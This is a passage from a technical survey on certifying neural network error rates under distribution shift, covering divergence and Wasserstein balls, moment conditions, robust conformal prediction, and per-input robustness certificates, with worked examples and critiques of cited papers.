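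In practice, $E$ and $V$ come from a sample. Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a similar inequality for the standard deviation, so that both limits hold simultaneously with probability 99%. For 10,000 test examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this adds 1.6 percentage points to the mean and 3.3 to the standard deviation.

The printed version of this result, the paper's Corollary 3.1, seems to mistakenly omit the allowance for the mean from the first term of the bound. At radius zero, the printed bound is therefore just the average loss on the test set, which falls below the true average about half the time. The appendix derives the result correctly, so we can restore the missing term, which adds 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 3.6 points for 2,000. It is unclear which version produced the paper's plots.

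### What the experiments test

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for four large networks of the time: EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They certified the error rate and the Jensen–Shannon loss, a bounded alternative to cross-entropy. To their knowledge, these were the first nontrivial certificates of this kind at the scale of ImageNet. The method needs only a network's losses on a test set, so the network's size hardly matters and the same calculation would work for any current classifier.

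They also certified the AUC for two pairs of classes, such as birds and horses from CIFAR-10. As in section 4, the AUC is the average of a right-or-wrong outcome over pairs of examples, with one example from each class. If the distribution of images in each class shifts by a Hellinger distance of at most $\rho$, the distribution of independently drawn pairs shifts by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. A radius of 0.1 for each class gives a radius of 0.14 for the pairs.

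To see how loose the certificates are for more specific shifts, they generated 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies in CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some of which removed classes or introduced unseen ones. Every resulting error rate fell within the certified limits, but there was a clear gap between the error rates and the limits. They attribute the gap partly to random sampling, which may miss the worst case, and partly to the many other kinds of shift that the ball contains.

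The second reason can matter a lot. Suppose a classifier has an overall error rate of 5% on ten equally common classes, and one class disappears. The Hellinger distance is 0.23, and the certificate bounds the new error rate at 27%. But the remaining nine classes keep their error rates, so the overall rate can't exceed 5.6%, which it reaches if the missing class had no errors. If we know that only the class frequencies will change, we should work with the ten class error rates instead of the overall rate.

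Another test used handwritten digits with misleading colours. In the training data, the digits 0–4 were green and 5–9 were red. The classifier learned to separate the two groups perfectly but failed when the colours were swapped. Weber and colleagues mixed the original and colour-swapped datasets, with a share $\gamma$ of the images from the original, and found that the certificates were quite tight.

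The test guarantees that result. The mixture lies at a Hellinger distance of $\sqrt{1-\sqrt\gamma}$ from the original distribution, and for a classifier with no errors under $P$, the certificate at that distance is exactly $1-\gamma$. Such a classifier reaches this error rate on the mixture if it gets every swapped image wrong. The mixture is therefore a worst-case distribution, so the experiment confirms the formula but does not show how tight it would be for another shift.

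They also compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates on small networks and synthetic data. The inputs form two Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the shift moves every input by the same vector. The Hellinger certificate was tighter, and unlike the other two, it did not become looser for wider or deeper networks.

However, the result depends on the width of the clusters. Moving all inputs by 0.28 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.1 in this test. If the clusters were ten times narrower, the same movement would give a Hellinger distance of 0.80, while the Wasserstein distance would still be 0.28. The certified upper bound on the error rate of a classifier with 5% errors would then be 98%.

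### Failures that never occurred in testing

If the classifier is correct on every input that $P$ produces, then $p=0$ and reweighting $P$ cannot create a failure. The worst-case error rate is then the largest probability that a distribution in the ball can place on inputs that $P$ never produces (listed in the table in section 1). At a radius of 0.1, this is 10% for total variation, 2% for Hellinger, and zero for Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared.

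For a right-or-wrong loss, new inputs matter only when $p=0$, because otherwise reweighting already achieves the worst case. For losses with more values, they can matter at any $p$. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) notes that if a ball admits new inputs, the distributions with a density relative to $P$ are only part of it. A calculation limited to those distributions may therefore give a false certificate for the whole ball.

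Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) show in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* that when $P$ is a finite dataset and the possible inputs form a closed and bounded set, some worst-case distribution puts all its probability on the data points and at most one new input, which has the largest loss of any possible input. We can't find that largest loss by testing a black box, so Weber and colleagues assume a known maximum $M$.

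Blanchet and colleagues list which divergences allow new inputs, but they appear to be wrong that the version of chi-squared with $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2/s$ excludes them. A divergence excludes new inputs only if $\varphi(s)/s$ tends to infinity as $s$ grows, and here it tends to 1. A ball of radius 0.1 for this divergence allows an error rate of up to 9.1% even if $p=0$.

None of these numbers measures how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The 2% from the Hellinger ball and the zero from the Kullback-Leibler ball hold for every classifier that is perfect under $P$, including one that misclassifies every input outside the support of $P$.

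A test can't establish that $p$ is exactly zero. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent inputs from $P$. If its true error rate were above 0.046%, the chance of this would be below 1%. We can therefore use 0.046% in place of $p$, with 99% confidence.

| Divergence, radius 0.1 | Worst case if $p$ is exactly 0 | Worst case after 10,000 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10.0% | 10.0% |
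| Hellinger | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Chi-squared | 0% | 0.7% |
| Kullback-Leibler, $D(Q,P)$ | 0% | 3.1% |
| Kullback-Leibler reversed, $D(P,Q)$ | 9.5% | 9.8% |

For the Kullback-Leibler ball, the error rate rises from 0% to 3.1% because the ball allows large increases in the probability of rare inputs. To certify an error rate of at most 1% for this ball at the same radius, we would need about 27 million tests without a failure. The chi-squared ball would need about 5,500, and no number of tests would be enough for the other three balls.

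The 0.046% limit comes from the exact probability of seeing no failures and is much lower than the limit from Hoeffding's inequality. Weber and colleagues' general result, with the missing term restored, gives a Hellinger certificate of 4.5% for the same data, compared with 2.6% in the table.

### Adding moment conditions to the ball

A divergence ball may contain distributions that we have reason to exclude. For example, we might know that the share of night images will stay the same, even though other properties may change. We can add this information as a moment condition, $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]=m$, where $g$ is 1 for night images and 0 for the rest.

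For any multiplier $\eta$, we can write the loss as $\eta g+(\ell-\eta g)$. The expectation of $\eta g$ is $\eta m$ under every distribution that meets the condition. The remainder, $\ell-\eta g$, is another loss, so we can apply the bound for the ball to it and add $\eta m$. The result is a valid certificate for every $\eta$.

For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the expectation of any loss by its mean under $P$ plus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P}$. If the mean of $g$ stays at its value under $P$, the combined bound is

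$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell-\eta g)}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression of the loss on $g$. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance of the loss that this regression explains. The certificate is then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

For a classifier with 5% errors and a radius of 0.1, a statistic with $R^2=\tfrac12$ lowers the certificate from 11.9% to 9.9%, while one with $R^2=\tfrac1{10}$ lowers it only to 11.5%. With several statistics, $R^2$ comes from a multiple regression of the loss on all of them. The calculation still needs only the losses and the statistics on data from $P$. To keep the certificate sound for a finite sample, we should choose $\eta$ on one part of the data and estimate the mean and variance on another.

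Suppose a faulty camera produces 2.56% of the images and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Its mistakes on other images make up another 2.44% of the total. A flag for the faulty camera then explains half the variance in the classifier's errors. If the share of faulty-camera images stays fixed, the worst distribution raises the other mistakes to 7.31%, for a total of 9.9%, so the certificate is tight.

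Suppose instead that all mistakes occur at night, and night images make up 9.52% of the data. A flag for night images again explains half the variance, so the formula again gives 9.9%. But the error rate can't exceed 9.52%, the share of night images. The formula's value is slightly too high because reaching it would require negative probabilities for the night images that the classifier gets right.

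The mean of $g$ may also change by a known amount. If the share of faulty-camera images rises to 4%, this uses up about 0.008 of the radius, and the worst-case error rate becomes 11.1%. Section 8 covers whether data can establish such a share or the radius.

Moment conditions can also limit failures that $P$ never produces. The squared distance $D(x)$ has an average of exactly $n$ for every distribution with the same mean and covariance (section 3). If a pointwise verifier proves the classifier correct wherever $D(x)$ is below $50n$, then by Markov's inequality the moments alone limit the error rate to 2%, whereas a total variation ball of radius 0.1 alone limits it to 10%.

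With both conditions, the limit can be much lower. Suppose that $D(x)=n$ for every input from $P$, as happens when the coordinates are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Any $Q$ in the ball shares at least 90% of its probability with $P$, and that part contributes at least $0.9n$ to the average of $D$. The rest can contribute at most $0.1n$. Since every failure has $D(x)\ge50n$, the error rate is at most $0.1/50$, or 0.2%, which is a tenth of the better limit from a single condition.

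For Kullback-Leibler balls, the dual bound can be tight. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) studies the average of the worst outcomes of a single variable whose distribution has a fixed mean $\bar\mu$ and lies in a ball around a standard Gaussian. The paper proves that the best dual bound equals the worst-case risk if the ball's radius is greater than $\bar\mu^2/2$, which is the divergence needed to move the Gaussian's mean to $\bar\mu$ without changing its shape.

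The 2024 paper with the isotonic constraint uses a different kind of prior knowledge, requiring the density ratio to be monotone in a known order of the inputs. The constraint would be suitable if, for example, we expect older patients to become more common after deployment but do not know by how much.

Blanchet and colleagues also combine divergences with moment conditions, but their conditions constrain weights attached to the inputs. An adversary can change both an input and its weight, at a cost, and the moment conditions require the weights to average 1, either overall or separately for each original data point. If moving an input has infinite cost, only the weights can change, and the right choice of cost gives an f-divergence ball. The framework also covers Wasserstein balls.

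Their main result therefore combines reweighting with movement. Unlike the chi-squared formula above, it doesn't fix a statistic of the inputs, such as the share of night images. Later work, including *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (2026), develops the theory of such problems further.

### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

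A classifier can return several labels when its prediction is uncertain. Conformal prediction chooses these prediction sets so that they contain the correct label with a stated probability, say 90%. It gives every possible label a score, which is high if the label is unlikely according to the network, and includes all labels with scores up to a threshold. The threshold is the 90% quantile of the correct labels' scores in a calibration dataset, with a small correction for sample size.

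This guarantee assumes that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Cauchois and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails, using nine regression datasets, where the prediction sets are intervals. They made some inputs more common based on their position along the direction in which the data vary most. Intervals that should have contained the correct answer 95% of the time often fell short of that rate, sometimes by a lot, even for small shifts.

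They solve this by calibrating at a higher coverage level. A prediction set either contains the correct label or doesn't, so we can count a miss as an error and use the two-outcome reduction. To guarantee 90% coverage over a ball, we find the value of $p$ whose worst-case error rate is 10%.

| Divergence, radius 0.1 | Calibration level needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 96.1% |
| Hellinger | 96.8% |
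| Kullback-Leibler, $D(Q,P)$ | 98.3% |
| Total variation | 100% |

For total variation, the threshold would have to be at least as high as every score a correct label can have under $P$, and a finite sample isn't enough to determine how high that is.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that using a finite calibration set lowers the guaranteed coverage very little. For the chi-squared ball in the table and 1,000 calibration examples, the guaranteed coverage is 89.98%, and a further small correction restores 90%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage for a particular set may be lower. Their printed chi-squared formula has an extra factor of 2 under the square root because it is for a divergence defined with half of $(s-1)^2$. Using it with the definition in this section is sound but makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

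Their theorem covers only divergences that exclude new inputs, such as Kullback-Leibler. More recent work applies the method to total variation, where coverage of $\beta$ under $P$ remains at least $\beta-r$ after the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the method to monitor whether a system is likely to violate a requirement. The paper assumes a limit on the divergence between distributions of whole trajectories, the sequences of states a system passes through. Each trajectory has a single score, so by the data processing inequality the same limit holds for the distributions of scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same correction to plan safe actions in a changing environment.

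Protecting against every shift in a ball can make prediction sets very large. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) obtains smaller sets by separating changes in the inputs from changes in how labels depend on them. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead allows every score to move by up to $\varepsilon$ and a fraction $\rho$ of the probability mass to move anywhere. We keep the original coverage by raising the calibration level by $\rho$ and then adding $\varepsilon$ to the threshold. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the total variation correction.

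Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, object that total variation ignores where the scores move. A shift may leave coverage unchanged at one threshold and greatly reduce it at another, but its total variation distance is the same at both. They bound the loss of coverage with a Wasserstein distance between the score distributions and train the network to keep that distance small. On six datasets, their prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those from a worst-case method, but coverage could still differ from the target by 3.2%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares conformal prediction with Wasserstein balls as two ways to choose a threshold that remains valid after a shift.

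## What can be certified when inputs may move a limited average distance?

The divergence bounds of the previous section need only the network's losses on data from $P$. A Wasserstein ball also allows new inputs near the old ones, so a certificate must account for the network's losses on those inputs too. The dual bound does this by subtracting from each new input's loss a penalty that grows with its distance from the original input.

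### A price on distance

Write $\ell(z)$ for the network's loss at a labelled input $z$. For a price $\lambda\ge0$, let

$$\phi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z',z)^p\big].$$

This is the highest loss that we can reach from $z$ after subtracting the cost of the move. For every pair of points, the definition gives

$$\ell(z')\le\phi_\lambda(z)+\lambda\,d(z',z)^p .$$

Now take any $Q$ in the ball and a transport plan that turns $P$ into $Q$ at an average cost of at most $r^p$. Averaging both sides over the plan gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda]+\lambda r^p$. As with moment sets, every price gives a sound bound. The best price gives the worst-case risk itself:

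$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda(Z)]\Big\}.$$

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state this equality for continuous losses and transport costs.

Consider a network of two ReLU neurons whose output, $\max(x,0)-\max(x-1,0)$, is also its loss. The loss is 0 for negative inputs, rises steadily to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. Suppose that every input from $P$ equals −1, and take a ball of order 1 and radius 0.2. The only move that can pay off is to $x=1$, which raises the loss by 1 and costs $2\lambda$. So $\phi_\lambda(-1)$ is the larger of 0 and $1-2\lambda$, and the bound is

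$$0.2\lambda+\max(0,\,1-2\lambda).$$

It is smallest at $\lambda=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0.1. Moving a tenth of the inputs from −1 to 1 gives an average move of 0.2 and attains this value.

$P$ is the only distribution on the right-hand side of the dual. If $P$ is a test set of 10,000 images, the calculation requires 10,000 separate searches, one around each image, for each value of the dual multiplier that we try. The searches have no fixed limit on distance, so an image near a point of much higher loss may move far while others stay where they are. The multiplier determines how much the loss must increase for an image to move a given distance.

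For a loss between 0 and 1, moving an input farther than $\lambda^{-1/p}$ incurs a penalty larger than any possible increase in the loss, so each search covers a bounded region. The search is still hard for a deep network because the loss can have many local maxima in that region. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the best point is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Stopping at a local maximum that is not global gives a value below $\phi_\lambda(z)$, so the resulting certificate may be false.

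### Lipschitz certificates

The simplest way to avoid the search is to set the price so high that no move pays. A loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For a ball of order 1 and $\lambda=L$, staying at $z$ is always optimal, so $\phi_L(z)=\ell(z)$ and the dual gives

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+Lr .$$

The same bound holds for every higher order, because a ball of order $p$ lies inside the ball of order 1 with the same radius. Computing the bound requires no search and no access to the data beyond the average loss. The zero-one loss has no finite $L$ because it jumps at the decision boundary, so the next section covers it separately.

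The usual way to bound $L$ for a deep network is to multiply the norms of its layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU neurons never increase distances, so they do not increase the product. For five layers of norm 3, followed by a loss that changes no faster than the network's output, this gives $L\le3^5=243$. At a radius of 0.01, the certificate then adds 2.43 to the average loss, which makes it useless if the loss cannot exceed 1. To keep the addition below 0.05, the radius would have to be about 0.0002.

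The product is often far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as possible. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 0.3. Computing the true constant would remove this error but is itself a hard problem.

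Even the true constant may give a loose certificate. In the two-neuron example, $L$ is exactly 1, so the bound at radius 0.2 is 0.2, twice the worst-case risk. The constant is the slope of the loss at its steepest, between 0 and 1, but all the inputs are at −1 and must cross a flat stretch before the loss rises.

### Making the search easy

Sinha and colleagues instead choose networks for which gradient ascent can solve the search exactly. They use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, which corresponds to a ball of order 2. The penalty $\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$ curves upwards at the same rate everywhere. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then

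$$\ell(x')-\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

is strongly concave whenever $2\lambda>K$. It then has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

For example, the loss $1/(1+e^{-x})$ has $K\approx0.096$, so a penalty weight of 0.05 is high enough. If all inputs are 0, the loss is 0.5. The search moves the inputs to about 1.5, where the loss is 0.817, or 0.705 after subtracting the penalty. The certificate is therefore $0.05r^2+0.705$, which is tight at $r=1.5$, the distance that the inputs moved. At other radii, the same weight gives a sound but looser bound. The bound is 0.755 at $r=1$ and 0.905 at $r=2$, while the worst-case losses are 0.731 and 0.881.

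ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition because the gradient jumps where a neuron switches on. Suppose the loss is $\max(x,0)$, the input is −0.1 and the penalty weight is 1. The loss is flat around the input, so gradient ascent stays there and returns 0. Moving to 0.4 would give a loss of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.25, so the correct value is 0.15. A higher weight removes the problem for this input, but at any weight the search still fails for inputs close enough to the jump. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), whose gradient changes continuously.

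Large radii cause a different difficulty, because a tight bound there usually needs a lower penalty on moving inputs, and below $K/2$ the search may again have several local maxima. If we keep the higher penalty, the bound remains sound but grows with the square of the radius and soon becomes too large to be useful. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic at lower penalties.

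To cover a ball around the underlying distribution rather than the training set, their Theorem 3 adds a statistical term. With high probability, the worst-case risk is at most

$$\lambda r^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(Z_i)+\epsilon_n ,$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are the training examples. The theorem holds for all parameter values of the network at once, so it applies even after training on the same data. In exchange, $\epsilon_n$ grows with the size of the model class. For a class with $k$ parameters it is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 4 for a million parameters and 60,000 examples, before any constants. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for security-critical uses.

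A fresh test set makes this statistical term much smaller. If we fix the network and $\lambda$ before looking at the test data, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then so does $\phi_\lambda$, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. For 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the statistical term is 0.015 for a network of any size. Sinha and colleagues also give a bound with no statistical term, but it covers only the ball around the particular test set used.

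Their main experiment used MNIST and a network with three convolutional layers and ELU activations. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. Test accuracy was at least 99%, as it was for the networks they trained in other ways. In their plot, the certificate lies above the worst-case loss on the test set at the radii shown. But the plot omits $\epsilon_n$, so it doesn't show a valid certificate for the underlying distribution.

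The search was also not provably exact for every image. At the distance penalty they used for training, the search objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty, more than 10% of the images had a non-concave objective. They suggest checking concavity approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each data point, but this doesn't rule out a second peak elsewhere in the region the search must cover.

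### Estimates from the gradient

For small radii, the gradient of the loss at the data points gives a much cheaper estimate. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, attributes this approach to several earlier works, including one by Bai and others from 2023. For a ball of order 2, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2\big]} .$$

Moving an input a short distance $t$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by about $t\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert$. When the limit on average distance is small, the average loss rises most if each input moves in proportion to the size of its gradient, which gives the formula. For a smooth loss, the formula's error shrinks faster than the radius. With the loss $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and all inputs at 0, the estimate at radius 0.1 is 0.525, which matches the worst-case risk to three decimal places.

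The estimate is not an upper bound, because the gradient contains no information about the loss further away. In the two-neuron example, the loss is flat at −1, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 0 at every radius. The table shows the true worst-case risk for balls of different orders, with the Lipschitz bound for comparison.

| Radius | Worst case, order 1 | Worst case, order 2 | Worst case, order ∞ | Lipschitz bound |
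|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For order 2, the worst-case risk is $r^2/4$, so an estimate of 0 is reasonable at a radius of 0.2, where the risk is 0.01, and badly wrong at 2, where it is 1. For order 1, the worst-case risk is $r/2$, so the same estimate is off by half the radius, however small the radius is. Order 1 lets a tiny share of the inputs move far while adding little to the average distance, so the gradient at the starting point may be uninformative even for the smallest balls.

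The estimate can also be too high. For the loss $1/(1+e^{-x})$ at radius 1.5, it gives 0.875 instead of 0.818. It is useful for comparing how sensitive networks are to small shifts, but it is not a certificate without a bound on the neglected terms.

### Concave certificates

Chu's own method keeps track of how much the loss can rise over every distance, not just the steepest rate. The growth rate of the loss at a data point $z$ is

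$$\Delta(z,t)=\sup\{\ell(z')-\ell(z):d(z',z)\le t\},$$

the largest increase within distance $t$. Let $\Delta^{\max}(t)$ be the largest growth rate over all the data points. For order 1, let $C$ be the least concave majorant of $\Delta^{\max}$, the lowest function on or above it that never curves upwards. Chu proves that

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+C(r).$$

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. A move of length $t$ raises the loss by at most $C(t)$, and since $C$ is concave, the average of $C(t)$ is at most $C$ evaluated at the average length. For order $p$, the same argument applies with $t^p$ in place of $t$.

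In the two-neuron example, the growth rate at −1 is 0 up to distance 1 and then rises to 1 at distance 2. Its least concave majorant is the line $t/2$ up to distance 2. The certificate at radius 0.2 is therefore 0.1, which is tight, whereas the Lipschitz bound is 0.2.

The method does not require the loss to be Lipschitz or differentiable. It also shows when no certificate is possible. For a linear model with squared-error loss, the worst-case risk over a ball of order 1 is infinite. Moving a share $s$ of the inputs by $r/s$ uses the whole radius $r$ and adds on the order of $s(r/s)^2=r^2/s$ to the average loss, which grows without bound as $s$ shrinks. For order 2, the worst-case risk is finite.

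Chu also proves a lower bound on the worst-case risk by moving every data point the same average distance $r$. For order 1, this means moving a share $r/t$ of each point's probability by the distance $t\ge r$ that adds the most loss. The two bounds are equal in special cases, such as a linear model with absolute error and a ball of order 1, but can otherwise differ. Suppose 90% of the inputs in the two-neuron example are at −1 and 10% are at 0, where the loss begins to rise. At radius 0.2, the lower bound is 0.11 and the concave certificate is 0.20. The dual gives the true value, 0.15, which results from moving all the inputs at 0 and a few of those at −1 to 1.

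The comparison with the dual explains the gap. In terms of the growth rate,

$$\phi_\lambda(z)-\ell(z)=\sup_{t\ge0}\big[\Delta(z,t)-\lambda t^p\big].$$

The dual averages this quantity over the data points. The concave certificate replaces $\Delta(z,t)$ with $\Delta^{\max}(t)$, which treats every input as being as vulnerable as the worst one. The certificate is therefore never tighter than the dual. Computing the growth rates exactly is generally intractable for a deep network, as is the search in the dual.

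### A score for each layer

For deep networks, Chu proposes a looser bound that is computed layer by layer. An adversarial score of a layer is a concave, non-decreasing function $F(t)$ that limits how far the layer's output can move when any input moves by $t$. A layer with score $F_1$ followed by one with score $F_2$ has the combined score $F_2(F_1(t))$. Another rule covers products of layers, which appear in the attention mechanism of modern language models.

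This helps when activations level off. A single tanh neuron has the score $2\tanh(t/2)$, which has slope 1 at $t = 0$ and never exceeds 2. For five layers, each with one tanh neuron and a weight of 3, the Lipschitz product is again 243. If the input moves by 0.01, the product bounds the change in the output by 2.43, while the score bounds it by 1.63.

The benefit shrinks quickly with width, because a small movement spread over many neurons leaves each one in the steep part of its curve. With 100 neurons in each layer and the same norm of 3, the score limits the output's movement to 2.42, almost the same as the Lipschitz product. For linear layers and ReLU activations, Chu's scores equal the Lipschitz bounds, so they don't improve the bound for the five-layer ReLU network of norm 3 unless a later layer or the loss levels off.

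The scores also don't depend on where the data lie. In the two-neuron example, the steepest rise from any starting point is 1 per unit of distance, so the score gives 0.2 at a radius of 0.2, the same as the Lipschitz certificate, and loses the advantage of measuring growth at −1.

Chu gives softmax the same printed score as the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which appears to be wrong. If two labels with logits of −0.5 and 0.5 swap values, each logit moves by 1 and the confidence in each label changes by 0.46, but the printed formula for the largest change in any coordinate allows only 0.24. Any certificate that uses this formula, including Chu's for attention, could therefore be false. Doubling $t$ in the formula gives a correct bound for this example.

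The error does not affect Chu's main numerical test, because the network used there has no softmax layer. That network, with two layers of 16 tanh neurons, predicted the travel time to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations on a map. Chu computed certificates for radii up to 0.001 and found the adversarial score tighter than the Lipschitz certificate throughout. The adversarial score was also steadier during training than the gradient estimate. The paper plots these results but does not list the values.

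The radius allows larger changes than it appears to, because the test also lets the labels change, and moving every label by one unit of travel time uses 0.0001 of the radius. A radius of 0.001 therefore allows every label to move by 10 units, which alone can raise the average absolute error by 10. The gradient estimate in the comparison uses only the gradient with respect to the location, so it does not include these label changes.

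Chu's other experiment used convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images with slightly perturbed inputs. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as the networks became wider or deeper. This supports Chu's theory of how robust training generalises, but Chu did not compute a certificate for any of the networks.

### Passing the ball through the network

The methods above bound one loss at a time. We could instead compute a Wasserstein ball that contains every possible distribution of the network's output, and then use it to check any requirement on that output. If a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, it turns every transport plan for the inputs into a plan for the outputs whose average distance is at most $L$ times as large, so it maps a ball of radius $r$ around $P$ into a ball of radius $Lr$ around the output distribution under $P$.

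That new centre rarely has a closed form. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, replace $P$ with a distribution on finitely many points, which $f$ can map one by one. They divide the input space into regions and move each region's probability to a single point. The average distance of this move bounds the error.

For example, suppose $P$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and we replace it with ten equally likely points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. This moves the probability an average distance of 0.025, so a ball of order 1 and radius 0.1 around $P$ lies inside a ball of radius 0.125 around the ten points. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant 3, the outputs lie in a ball of radius 0.375 around the ten output values. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of regions and points can make the error from this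 replacement as small as we like. They place the points where most of the probability lies, instead of covering the whole space with a fine grid. Their tests include a ten-dimensional neural network model.

In a control system, the output of one step is the input to the next, so errors accumulate. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, the radius grows 38-fold over 20 steps. With a constant of 0.9 and a new error of 0.01 at each step, the radius settles at no more than 0.1, because old errors shrink as fast as new ones arrive. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues prove a convergence result of this kind under conditions on $f$, so predictions can extend over an unlimited number of steps.

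*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) uses such balls to plan robot motion when the distributions of the starting state and the disturbances are unknown. Its planner learns a ball from samples and propagates it while searching for a route. Because the radius may grow at every step, the planner occasionally starts a new search tree from a promising state and learns a smaller ball there from simulated runs. With a stated confidence, every route it returns keeps the collision probability below a limit at each step and reaches the goal with at least the required probability.

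They tested the planner on several robots, including a neural network model of a tractor with a trailer, and report higher success rates and shorter planning times than comparable methods. The guarantee assumes a Lipschitz constant for the robot's dynamics, so when the dynamics are a neural network, the planner needs a proven bound on that constant. A loose bound makes the balls grow faster and the search trees shorter.

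## How do per-input robustness guarantees certify accuracy over a Wasserstein ball?

For the error rate, one number per input can replace the searches of the previous section. Moving a correctly classified input raises the zero-one loss only if the network mislabels the new input, and moving it further cannot raise the loss above 1. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from an input $x$ with correct label $y$ to the nearest input that the network does not label $y$. If the network already mislabels $x$, $d(x)=0$. The distribution of $d(x)$ under $P$ determines the worst-case error rate for every Wasserstein radius and order.

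Pointwise verifiers prove lower bounds on $d(x)$, which are enough for a certificate. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the Wasserstein ball and $r(x)$ is the certified radius of the input $x$.

### An adversary with a transport budget

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for a finite dataset the worst-case error rate solves a fractional knapsack problem. The name comes from a thief who fills a bag of limited capacity and may take part of an item. Here the capacity is the transport budget $\varepsilon^p$. Each of $n$ inputs holds probability $1/n$, and the adversary chooses how much of it, $v_i$, to count as an error after moving it to the nearest one:

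$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,d(x_i)^p\le\varepsilon^p,\qquad 0\le v_i\le\tfrac1n .$$

Misclassifying any unit of probability lowers accuracy by the same amount, so the adversary starts with the inputs that need the least movement. Inputs that the network already mislabels need none. The adversary then moves correctly classified inputs, starting with those closest to being misclassified, until the transport budget runs out, perhaps moving only part of the last input's probability. Ho-Nguyen and Wright allow a general transport cost, and setting it to the distance raised to the power $p$ gives the Wasserstein ball of order $p$.

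Suppose a network mislabels 5% of the test images. Another 5% are at distance 0.2 from their nearest error, 10% at distance 0.5, and the remaining 80% at distance 2. The Wasserstein ball has radius 0.05.

- For order 1, moving the images at distance 0.2 costs 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The other 0.04 of the budget moves 8% of the images by 0.5, so the worst-case error rate is 18%.
- For order 2, the budget is only 0.0025. The images at distance 0.2 use 0.002 of it, and the rest moves 0.2% of the images by 0.5. The worst-case error rate is 10.2%.
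- For order ∞, no image may move further than 0.05, so the error rate stays at 5%.

The same calculation gives the largest radius for a target error rate. The worst-case error rate is at most $\rho$ exactly when moving the fraction $\rho$ of inputs closest to errors until they are misclassified would use at least the whole budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright state this as a condition on the CVaR of the distance, which here is the average of the smallest fraction $\rho$ of distances. In the example, an error rate of at most 10% requires a radius of at most 0.01 for order 1 and 0.045 for order 2.

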